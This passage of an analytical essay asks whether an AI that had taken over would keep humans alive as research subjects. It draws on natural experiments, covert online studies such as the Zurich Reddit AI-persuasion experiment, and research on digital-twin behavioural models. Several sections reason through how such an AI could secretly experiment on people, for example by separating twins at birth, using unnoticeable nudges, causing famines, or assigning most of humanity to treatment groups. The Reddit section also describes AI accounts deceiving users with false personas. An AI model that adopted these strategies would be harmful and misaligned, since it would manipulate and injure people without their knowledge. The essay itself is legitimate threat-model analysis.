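The order of events rules out some explanations. If people in the town became lonely years before they began to sleep badly, their bad sleep did not cause their loneliness. A hidden cause could still have produced the loneliness first and the bad sleep later, just as falling air pressure moves a barometer before it brings a storm. People also act on what they expect, so one event can come before another without causing it, as when couples buy a cot before their baby is born.

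Sometimes the pattern of chance variation shows which of two things causes the other. If somebody rolls a die, tosses a coin, and adds one to the roll when the coin lands heads, an observer who sees many pairs of rolls and totals can tell that the total depends on the roll, because the extra point turns up equally often whatever the roll. Anyone who thought the total came first would have to explain why the extra point is always there when the total is seven and never when it is one. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) notes that the direction may be recoverable when the data contain a suitable second source of randomness. The method doesn't work for the lonely town, whose figures are the same in both directions, and it assumes that chance influences are independent of the cause.

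Observers learn most from natural experiments, in which something other than the researcher assigns people to different conditions more or less at random. In 1969 the US government drew birth dates by lottery to decide which young men to conscript first for the Vietnam War. The economist Joshua Angrist used the lottery to estimate how military service affected earnings, and found that in the early 1980s white veterans earned about 15% less than comparable men who had not served. Simply comparing veterans with other men would have mixed up the effects of service with the effects of whatever had led some men to volunteer.

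Weather can serve as a lottery too. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain to test whether moods spread between Facebook friends. Similar posts alone prove little, because friends may be alike or have had the same experiences. Rain made people's status messages gloomier, and it also changed the messages of their friends in cities where it was not raining. The friends' own weather could not explain that, so they had most likely reacted to what they read.

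An AI that watched billions of people would find far more of these accidents than human economists have, and could answer many causal questions without interfering in anyone's life. But it could study only the variation that accidents happened to produce. Rain changes people's moods slightly for a day or two, which reveals little about the effects of years of misery, and no lottery decides who brings up a child.

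### Children in Romanian institutions

Under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler overthrown in 1989, Romania placed very large numbers of children in state institutions, where they had food and beds but little individual attention. Children who grew up there did badly, but that did not prove the institutions had harmed them. Many had been born to poor or ill mothers, and couples who adopted may have picked the healthiest children.

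The Bucharest Early Intervention Project used a lottery to try to answer the question. The researchers screened 187 children in institutions and excluded 51 for medical reasons such as genetic syndromes, according to *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*. That left 136 children from six institutions, aged six to 31 months. The study began in April 2001, and the researchers assigned the children by drawing names from a hat, as *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes. Half went to foster parents whom the team had recruited, trained and paid. The other 68 continued in the usual care, which at first mostly meant staying in the institutions. For comparison, the team followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

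In 2007 the researchers reported that the foster children had an average IQ of 81 at age four and a half, compared with 73 for the children randomly assigned to the usual care and 109 for those who had never lived in an institution. Children who moved to foster care before they were about two gained the most. Some benefits lasted. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the foster group was less irritable in their teens.

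Because the children who moved were chosen by a draw from a hat, the foster families are the best explanation for the eight-point gain. The larger gap, between the foster children and those who had never been in an institution, is much harder to interpret because the team did not assign anyone to the second group, whose members had different parents and probably healthier mothers. To measure the full effect of an institution on an ordinary child, a researcher would have to take children from their families by lottery and put them in one. No ethics committee would allow this, but a custodian AI would not need its permission.

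Even the real experiment troubled some ethicists, because the researchers had good reason to expect that children would do better in families, yet left half of them in institutions. Its defenders could reply that foster care hardly existed in Bucharest when the study began, so no child lost a place because of it. *Timing of Intervention Affects Brain Electrical Activity in Children* lists the rules that protected the children: any child could leave for adoption, government foster care or their own parents if the chance arose, no foster child could go back to an institution, and the government and a Romanian charity agreed to keep supporting the foster families after the study. Three American ethics boards approved the procedures. Parents gave consent where possible, and Bucharest's child protection commissions gave it otherwise.

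These rules made the data worse. Romania developed more foster care during the study, so many children assigned to usual care later left institutions. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children in the two groups had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions. The difference between the groups therefore probably understates the benefit of a family. An evidence review, *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, assessed six of the project's reports and rated all of them as raising some concerns about bias.

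The children in the Romanian experiment gained from it because the researchers wanted them to. The researchers gave up some precision so that children could leave institutions, and partly because of their early results, the government stopped placing most children under two in institutions. An experimenter who cared only about the data would have kept the usual-care children there until they grew up.

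### Twins whom an adoption agency separated

The drug example shows why scientists value identical twins. Nobody can live the same life twice under different conditions, but two people with nearly the same genes come closest to it. Twins who grow up together also share a home, so a researcher who wants to separate the influence of genes from that of upbringing would like to find twins who grew up apart.

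From the early 1960s the psychoanalyst Peter Neubauer followed a small number of identical twins, and one set of triplets, whom a New York adoption agency had placed with different families. The agency did not tell the adoptive parents that their child had a twin, and Neubauer's team told them only that the visits were part of a study of adopted children's development. For years researchers visited the homes to test and film the children. The triplets went to a working-class family, a middle-class family and a wealthy one, each of which had already adopted a girl through the same agency.

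The triplets found one another in 1980, when one started at a college that another had attended and strangers greeted him as a friend. One of the triplets killed himself in 1995. Other twins learned the truth much later, and some of them felt that the researchers had robbed them of a brother or sister. Neubauer never published full results, and Yale University holds the study's records under restrictions that run until the 2060s.

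People still dispute whether the agency separated the children for the sake of the study. Its psychiatric adviser, Viola Bernard, believed that twins did better apart because they would not compete for a mother's attention, and some later commentators argue that the agency would have separated them anyway. If so, Neubauer took advantage of an existing practice. But the study depended on the families not knowing, and the team kept the secret for as long as it could.

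The project achieved very little scientifically, because it had too few children and the agency chose their homes instead of assigning them at random. An AI that controlled maternity hospitals could correct both faults. About four in every thousand births produce identical twins, or roughly half a million pairs a year worldwide. If the AI took one newborn from some of these pairs and placed each in a randomly chosen home, nobody but a midwife would know that a second child had existed. The children would have ordinary parents and go to ordinary schools, and an outside observer could find nothing unnatural in their daily lives.

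### Experiments on people using the internet

Neubauer's team had to visit its subjects, but internet companies can run a field experiment (one within people's ordinary lives) by changing a few settings.

#### Facebook and mood

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 of its users saw of their friends' posts. Its News Feed already showed people only a selection of them. For some users, Facebook left out a portion of the posts with positive words, and for others, a portion of those with negative words. Each of these posts had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out on any one viewing, depending on the user. For control groups, the company left out a similar number of posts at random.

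People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand. They also used slightly more negative words. When Facebook removed negative posts instead, users' own posts became slightly more positive. These effects are so small that a study would need around 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the larger ones. Facebook had about 155,000 per group. Software counted the words and nobody read the posts, so the results can't distinguish a sadder person from one who thought a joke would be out of place.

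Users learned about the experiment when Facebook's Adam Kramer and two co-authors published it in June 2014, more than two years later. They argued that people had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they signed up. Many critics disagreed, and Verma wrote for the journal, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, that the company's practices might not have been "fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent". Cornell University, where the other authors had worked, said that its ethics board had no duty to review an experiment that Facebook had run for its own purposes. According to Swissinfo, Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way.

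Kramer had also worked on the rain study, which addressed the same question without disturbing anyone. The experiment let Facebook choose which emotion to remove and how much of it, whereas researchers relying on the weather could not control either.

#### LinkedIn and weak ties

An experiment on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, is a clearer case of watching and interfering giving opposite answers. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that people find jobs more through acquaintances than through close friends, because acquaintances know of openings that close friends haven't heard about. Later researchers with data on millions of people found that close friends seemed to help more. But ambitious or sociable people may both make more connections and get more jobs, and colleagues in the same trade tend to know the same people.

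LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature recommends new contacts. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied it so that some users saw more recommendations of close contacts and others saw more of distant ones. The first set of experiments, in 2015, covered over four million people, and the second, in 2019, covered more than 16 million. Participants made about two billion new connections, and 600,000 participants took new jobs.

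When the researchers looked only at which ties went with job moves, strong ties again came out ahead. When they used only the differences caused by the random assignment, moderately weak ties helped most. A new contact was more likely to lead to a job the more friends the two people had in common, up to about ten, after which the likelihood fell. When the researchers instead measured the strength of a tie by how often the two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. Even a superintelligence that knew only who was connected to whom and who changed jobs might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

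LinkedIn did not tell its users about the experiments, UPI (2022) reported. One of the researchers, Karthik Rajkumar, said that everyone on the site had been better off and nobody worse off. That is hard to reconcile with the result, since users who were assigned the less useful recommendations presumably missed some jobs they would have got with the others. LinkedIn also told the *New York Times*, in a story that NZ Herald carried, that the research had involved no "experimentation on members", but the published study counted those members as experimental subjects.

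#### AI accounts on Reddit

In both cases a company changed which real messages or people its users came across. Researchers at the University of Zurich went further and added artificial people to ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and give a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers had AI-run accounts reply to 1,061 posts, assigning each post at random to one of three methods. In the first, an AI model saw only the post. In the second, another model first guessed the writer's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their previous posts, so that the reply could appeal to them. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on replies that had won deltas. The software wrote 16 drafts of each reply, chose one by comparing them against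 one another, and waited about 15 minutes before posting so that the reply wouldn't look suspiciously quick.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, gives ecological validity as a reason for working in secret. Earlier studies had mostly used paid volunteers who knew researchers were watching them. After removing posts that their writers later deleted, the team was left with 478 cases. Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, replies without personal information 17%, and replies in the forum's style 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. No user publicly said they suspected an AI.

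The difference between 18% and 17% is well within chance, so the experiment gives no good evidence that personal information helped. The comparison with humans is also weaker than it appears, because the team assigned posts at random among its three AI methods, not between AI and human replies, and more than half the posts dropped out of the analysis. Some of the persuasion may also have come from lies. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the researchers also falsely told the AI that the users had consented.

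The team disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators, who told the members in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company prepared legal demands. The researchers at first argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. They later apologised in full. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university warned the lead researcher but at first stood by its approval of the experiment. The university then told 404 Media that the team would not publish its results (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

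The subjects of all three online experiments found out because the researchers told them. A custodian AI would not need to publish its results or apologise for breaking a forum's rules, so it would not have those reasons to tell its subjects.

### How much an experimenter would need to change

Hidden field experiments avoid most of the problems described in the two previous sections. The subjects live in their own homes among their own friends, so their situations are realistic. They don't know that anyone is studying them, so they don't perform for an observer. The experimenter still learns about causes. An AI that wanted to understand people would have good reason to prefer this method to both the compound and pure observation.

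People in such a world could not tell that the AI was experimenting on them. It could lose a job application, seat two strangers next to each other on a train, or have a doctor's letter arrive a month late, and those affected would call it luck. If the AI chose at random whose letter came on time, even someone who compared many cases would see only the kind of variation that chance produces.

An AI that kept fewer people would have to run harsher experiments. The number of subjects needed falls with the square of the size of the effect, so an intervention that works ten times as strongly needs a hundredth of the subjects. Facebook could detect a change of one word in a thousand because it compared hundreds of thousands of people. An AI with a few hundred captives would have to treat them drastically to see a difference, whereas one with eight billion people could use nudges that nobody would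 notice, and so be less likely to be exposed.

This argument favors large populations living almost normally, but only for questions that small interventions can answer. Hiding a few cheerful posts for a week does not show what happens to a person who loses every friend. To learn how people respond to famine, torture or the loss of a child, the AI would need people who had suffered these things. It could cause them, or it could wait for them to happen, but would then have to find a natural experiment to separate their effects from their causes.

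### Control groups

An experimenter also needs people to whom nothing unusual happens. If the AI causes a famine in one district and crime rises there, it can't tell whether the famine was the cause until it has checked whether crime also rose in similar districts that had enough food. Alexander's version of this is grim, with half of humanity flourishing while the other half suffers, but the same logic would lead an AI to keep some people in comfort.

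The share it would keep there is fairly small. Suppose that it wants to compare k different treatments with one control group, and that results vary equally in all the groups. It gets the most precise comparisons when the control group is √k times as large as each treatment group, which puts a fraction

1 / (1 + √k)

of all the subjects in the control group. With one treatment, that is half of them. With 100 treatments, it is one in 11, and with 10,000 it is about 1%. One per cent of eight billion people is still 80 million, but the other 99% would be living under one experiment or another.

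Being in a control group can also be unsafe. In 2021 TikTok changed its video recommendations to stop them flooding users with harmful material, but kept about 15 million Americans, a tenth of its US users, on the old version for up to a year. According to a confidential document described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company wanted to know whether people would spend less time on the safer feed. The group included a 16-year-old boy whose feed showed him videos about suicide and self-harm, and who died by suicide in February 2022. New York's attorney general added the test to a lawsuit against the company in 2026. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in court that it sometimes leaves some users on the original version, but denied that this makes the platform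 less safe for them.

Nobody in that group saw anything change, because the experiment consisted of not improving the app they already used. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes a second kind of test alleged in the lawsuit. In 2023, TikTok allegedly gave some users a working button to reset recommendations they disliked and gave thousands of others a button that did nothing, so that it could compare what the two groups watched. One employee objected that this defeated the purpose of the feature.

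An AI that kept humans for data and wanted to test cures would have to leave some people untreated for comparison, as researchers at Tuskegee did with men who had syphilis. Ordinary lives in the control group would include ordinary diseases, and would last only as long as the AI had a use for the comparison.

A control group has to resemble the treatment group in everything except the treatment, so the controls need not live naturally. If the AI wanted to know how a drug affects people in tanks, it would compare them with other people in tanks. It would need controls who live normally only if it were studying departures from ordinary life, such as the closing of a town's schools. Since people in different groups might talk, trade or marry, the AI would often have to assign whole towns or countries to each group. Some societies would then escape a given experiment, and their inhabitants might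 have better lives than anyone else on Earth.

But a society left alone in one experiment could be used in the next. Internet companies run many tests at once on the same users, since a control in one test can be a subject in another. If an AI ran 20 such tests and independently assigned a random half of humanity to each control group, a person's chance of being a control in all 20 would be about one in a million. About 7,600 of eight billion people would live without interference, and they wouldn't know it.

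## How far records of past behaviour can replace living people

An AI that could predict the results of such experiments would not need to run them. It might predict them with a behavioural model, a program that predicts people's behaviour from records of their past behaviour, without reproducing their brains. If the model could answer every question the AI had about humans, an archive would be as useful for its research as a living population.

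Researchers now build most behavioural models from language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. A superintelligence could presumably build much better behavioural models, so the errors of current ones are a poor guide to its limits, except where those errors come from information missing from the records.

### Simulating a thousand people from interviews

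For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults about their lives for around two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person would. The real people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always give the same answers.

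In the original version, the simulations matched people's answers to a long-running American survey of attitudes 85% as often as people matched their own answers when asked again. A revision in 2026 used a newer model and added people's answers to other survey questions. The table shows how often each method matched people's first answers. It also shows how much of the gap each method closed between the accuracy of giving everybody the most common answer and the accuracy of people repeating their own answers.

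| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, plus training on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
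| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who knew nothing about an individual would score 75%. The interviews raised the score to 87%, which is only about half of the possible improvement.

A model can predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them. Suppose a woman answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always answers "yes" for her will be right 90% of the time. A very good model could therefore score above 100% when its accuracy is divided by people's own consistency.

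The simulations did much worse when people had to divide real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most information were off by 0.29, while guessing the average choice for everybody was off by 0.28. People's choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players behaved too much like people who care only about earnings, and giving them more information about the person did not fix this.

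Park and colleagues also repeated five published experiments with the simulations. Even in the best-informed simulations, the typical effect was 4.9 times as large as the real one, although experiments with large effects among people also tended to have large simulated effects. An AI that relied on these simulations would often have known which treatments had the largest effects but misjudged the size of those effects.

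### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model given one person's records and told to reply as that person. Researchers can build twins of 2,058 Americans from a public dataset, Twin-2K-500, which contains their answers to more than 500 questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues at Columbia University (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article, and put the same questions to their twins.

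Each twin was a model given hundreds of a person's answers to other questions. A twin that answered 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scored 0.833, because it missed by a sixth of the scale. The twins averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and the model with only basic facts such as age and income scored 0.746. By this measure, the hundreds of other answers improved predictions by almost nothing beyond what the basic facts provided.

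They helped a little more in telling people apart. The average correlation between twins and their humans was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the basic facts alone. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Even the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking ten people.

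Some successes may have come from descriptions of past experiments in the model's training data. People tend to stay with whichever option somebody has already selected for them, an effect psychologists have documented many times. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in one that the Columbia team had newly designed. Success on an experiment that may have been in the training data does not show that the model could predict people in a situation nobody has recorded.

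Peng and colleagues tried newer models, with little improvement. Park and colleagues did better in 2026. Their best simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation of no particular person 64% of the time. But their questions concerned attitudes much like those the interviews and surveys had covered, whereas the Columbia studies covered a wider range of subjects.

### Averages and individuals

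A model can accurately predict the average effect of a treatment without being able to predict who responds to it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. One tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described in different words. The effect was fairly close in the two groups, at 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their digital twins. But among people who had read the same description, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003.

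Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. In four of the 12, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction, although in two of these it was close to zero. These twins ran on a small model from 2025, so other twins might do better.

Wang and colleagues also measure how many people a twin can replace. If ρ is the correlation between people and twins within each condition, then n people with an unlimited supply of twins give roughly the same precision as

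n / (1 − ρ²)

people without twins. At the median correlation, adding any number of twins to 1,000 people is like adding one person. At the highest correlation in the study, 0.26, it is like adding 72.

An AI that wanted only averages might not care about individuals, but it would have to if it wanted to predict the effects of interfering, because different kinds of people can produce the same average for different reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes simulated groups that reproduced how cooperation develops among people but not how individuals decide whether to cooperate. According to the paper, such a model might forecast a familiar situation and still be useless for designing an intervention.

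A better model of individuals also does not guarantee a better model of the group. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports a test in which giving a model more information about people made its predictions for individuals worse but brought its predicted mix of answers closer to the real one, because its errors happened to cancel out.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a model of human behaviour in laboratory tasks, from Meta's language model Llama and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They translated 160 psychological experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and learning tasks, into plain text. The experiments had 60,092 participants, who made over ten million choices. The researchers trained the model to predict each choice from the instructions and what had happened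 so far.

Centaur was tested on a tenth of the participants, who had been kept out of its training. The typical probability it gave to the choice people actually made was about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. It beat those specialised models in all but one experiment.

The researchers then tested Centaur on tasks that differed from its training. It had trained on a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and it still predicted people well when the story was about magic carpets. It also handled a game with three options, though the closest training game had only two. Its training had included no logical reasoning tasks, and on these it improved only modestly on Llama, giving people's answers a typical probability of about 19%, compared with Llama's 15%.

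Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the sequence of choices. They replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always press J. A person following it would press J every time, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. Its predictions were less accurate than with the true instructions, so it was using the instructions to some extent.

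Oh and Gobet (2026) tested similar models more broadly in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. When they hid what participants had seen and the results of their choices, the models lost 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. The pattern of past choices therefore can't explain most of the models' success, but Liu and Ding's result is still evidence that Centaur does not follow instructions as a person would.

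Predicting somebody's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. In a game where the left button usually pays in the first half and the right button in the second, a program that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right most of the time, because people switch only occasionally. But if the same program plays the game, it may never switch from the left button. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play such a game, and in some runs it never switched. Centaur also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test that was not in its training.

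Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on its own in three tasks and found that it behaved much like people, including in a game where Namazova's team found large differences between the two. An AI that wanted to replace human subjects would need a model that passed this kind of test in every task, since without living people it would have no participant's previous choices to predict from.

Other critics think Centaur would be unsatisfactory even if it predicted everything. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur can't lead to a theory of cognition because it proposes no mechanism. An AI that only had to manage people could ignore the lack of a mechanism, unless it also wanted a general theory of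 minds.

More data of the same kind would not help much. Oh and Gobet trained models on a sixteenth of the participants, then an eighth, and so on, using all 160 experiments each time. The last doubling raised the typical probability of a correct prediction by less than 1%. Models a hundredth the size of Centaur matched it on familiar tasks, but on 18 new experiments larger models did clearly better and none seemed near a limit. The remaining errors came mostly from unfamiliar tasks, so an AI would learn more by putting a few people in new situations than by watching billions more in familiar ones.

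Centaur's makers have since assembled records of 208,021 participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training that turns language models into helpful assistants makes them worse at predicting people, and that this effect is larger in newer models. An AI could avoid this by using models without that training. The paper also reports that telling a model a participant's age, nationality, diagnosis and questionnaire results hardly improved its predictions of that person's choices. Together with the money games, this suggests that what people report about themselves predicts their opinions much better than it predicts their behaviour.

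### Predicting the course of a life

Laboratory choices take seconds, but in the Fragile Families Challenge 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out years later. The organisers gave them data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 items on each, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

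The organisers published the results in 2020. They scored each prediction by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared error of guessing the average)

so a perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for everybody scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11%. The best entries were barely better than a simple formula with four pieces of information chosen by a social scientist, and the teams tended to make large errors on the same families.

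A more intelligent predictor would probably not have done much better, since very different methods failed on the same cases. In 2024 some of the organisers reported that interviews with 40 of the families had shown that some causes were missing from the surveys and others had arisen after the surveys ended. A custodian AI with sensors in every home could record what the surveys missed. When a child was nine, it could not record a friendship that would begin at 13, though it might predict more of these later events than a researcher could.

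### Models that go out of date

The records also go out of date. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent language models how people in 40 countries would answer questions about religion, authority, tolerance and similar matters, and compared the answers with surveys from about 1999 to 2023. The models generally placed countries near their latest surveyed position, but several years behind it. They understated real changes, showed change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals. *ChronoCulture* (2026), which compares answers to individual survey questions over time, also finds that models understate change.

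The most worrying failure is missing a reversal, because a model can predict quite well by extending a trend until the trend turns. Several former Soviet countries moved back towards traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. An AI's takeover would be a larger shock than that, and records made beforehand could not include people's response to it.

Fresh data can keep a model's predictions accurate. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on more than 12 million published results from about 40 countries to predict how a group's answers would differ from the national result. Its predictions start from the latest national figure, so they rely on answers that people have just given to pollsters. On surveys conducted after the release of the underlying language model, 4.6% of its predicted answers would have had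 to change to match the real ones. Simply assuming that each group differed from the nation as much as last time did better, at 4.1%, and so did the strongest general-purpose models, which also received the national figure, at under 4%.

The model's predictions depend heavily on the starting figure. Imam, whose company sells such predictions, also asked the model how passengers would respond to the closure of a metro line. When it started from planners' usual estimate, it predicted that 11.8% would change their behaviour. Without that estimate it predicted 45%, a figure that hardly changed with the length of the delay.

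### Models trained on other models' output

An AI without living subjects could try to generate fresh data by simulating people and training the next model on the simulations. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tried something similar with text. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for nine generations. By then, a passage about medieval church-building had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this degradation model collapse.

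Rare behaviours disappear first when models learn from simulated people. Suppose one person in a thousand does something unusual, and the AI simulates a thousand people. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them does it. The behaviour would then be missing from the training data of a model that learned only from this simulation, and from that of any later models trained only on its output.

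Later in 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that Shumailov's team had thrown away the old data at each step. They kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the models no longer collapsed. In a simple statistical case they worked out why. If each generation's output replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the original error. If the data accumulate, it is at most

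1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original, which never exceeds 1.65 however long the process continues. After ten generations, the error has grown tenfold in one case and by 55% in the other.

Model collapse is therefore a reason for an AI to keep its archive, but only a weak reason to keep people. Although the archive prevents collapse, it has no record of what happened after it was made, so it can't keep the models up to date.

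### Dekan's argument that humanity cannot be compressed

The blogger Tom Dekan argues in *AI Needs Us?* that a superintelligence that wanted to know as much as possible would keep humanity, because no archive or model could contain everything that humanity does. He draws on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. The shortest program that reproduces a human life might be as long as the life. He adds that some processes, probably including human society, can only be predicted by running them step by step.

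Dekan also points to chaos as an obstacle to prediction. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and that predicting the 56th requires accounting for every particle in the universe. Dekan accepts that a rough model would be good enough for routine purposes, but thinks that an unexpected invention or cultural shift could make its predictions wrong.

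The point about compression applies to exact descriptions, and approximate ones can be much shorter. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points. Peng and colleagues did about as well with a summary of people's answers as with the full answers, which were ten times as long. Both results concern people's answers to questions, which are a small part of a life, but an AI interested only in those answers would not need the rest.

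One reader replied to Dekan that the only way to know more digits of π is to keep computing them, so a superintelligence would build ever larger computers and could use the atoms in human bodies to make them. Dekan answered that a superintelligence would prefer complex subjects such as humanity to simple ones such as π.

π is simple by the measure he chose, because a short program generates all its digits. But the most complex data by that measure are random, so an AI that ranked subjects by complexity would prefer noise to people, as Alexander objected. If it instead preferred patterns it could learn, as Schmidhuber's machine does, it would be interested in the parts of human life that a model can capture. Dekan needs something in between, such as patterns that keep appearing and that nobody could have foreseen. Human history seems to supply these, but complexity alone doesn't identify them.

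### Knowing the odds without knowing the outcome

Chaos limits predictions of particular events much more than predictions of how often things happen. Suppose that each collision multiplies the error in a billiard ball's position by ten. If a player knows the starting position to a hundredth of a millimetre, the error reaches a metre after five collisions, and measuring a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only three collisions. Yet anyone who has watched many shots can say how often the ball stops in the left half of the table. Weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but they know that January will be colder than July.

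Large groups of people can behave predictably. Laplace noted two centuries ago that the number of undeliverable letters in the Paris post stayed about the same from year to year, though nobody could have said who would write a wrong address. If each person independently had an 82% chance of returning a lost wallet, the share of eight billion people who would return one would usually be within a thousandth of a percentage point of 82%.

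Independence is the weakest assumption, because people copy one another. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some saw no download counts, while the rest were each placed in one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. One song came first in one world and 40th in another, although the best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well.

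Nobody could have predicted which song would win in a given world without running it, but after running eight, the researchers knew roughly how much luck mattered and which songs had a chance. Dekan is right that an AI would need to keep humanity going to find out which songs, religions or inventions actually succeed. But to learn how success works, it could run several small societies, or good models of them, and the outcome of one particular history would add little. It would need the original humanity only if it valued new events for themselves, and not just the laws behind them.

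Even then, if the only way to find out what a society will do is to work through every step, the AI could do that on a computer, provided it could emulate people in enough detail. Dekan replies that such simulated people would be alive, so switching them off would kill them. This would deter an AI that cared about them, but not one that cared only about knowledge.

### Living people as a check on the model

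Another of Dekan's readers agreed that an AI would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations, by comparing them with reality and correcting the errors, but said it would not need the humans afterwards. Dekan doubted that an AI could calibrate simulations of humanity successfully. The reader answered that even if simulation were possible, the AI would need the original to verify the simulation.

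Calibration needs few people. Wang and colleagues describe a standard method, in which the researcher takes the model's average prediction for everybody and adds its average error on the people whose answers are known. Suppose a model predicts that 75% of a country's people return lost wallets, and the AI tests 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The model had predicted 74% for these people, but 81% return the wallet, so the AI adds seven points and estimates 82% for the country. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way with 1,000 people, and less than one with 10,000.

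This undermines the calibration argument for keeping billions of people. An AI with a thousand questions could put them all to the same 10,000 people, unless one test affected the next. It would need far more people only to study rare behaviour or anything that depends on a whole society, such as a banking crisis. Because twins currently predict individuals so poorly, the 1,000 people in the example would have given almost as good an estimate without the model.

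How long the AI would need even these few people depends on what it wants the model for. If it wanted to know what people were like in the year of its takeover, a model that matched the records would stay accurate, because the correct answers would never change. If it wanted to predict living people who were still inventing things, it would have to keep checking on them, as pollsters do. To learn how people behave in situations no human had ever faced, it would need someone to put in those situations.

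The people in the sample must also live as the people they represent do, or they would mislead the AI as captive wolves misled zoologists about wild ones. If the AI kept only ten thousand people in a compound, it might still want to know what humanity would have done if left alone, but it could not check its model's answer.

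## Storing or emulating people instead of keeping them alive

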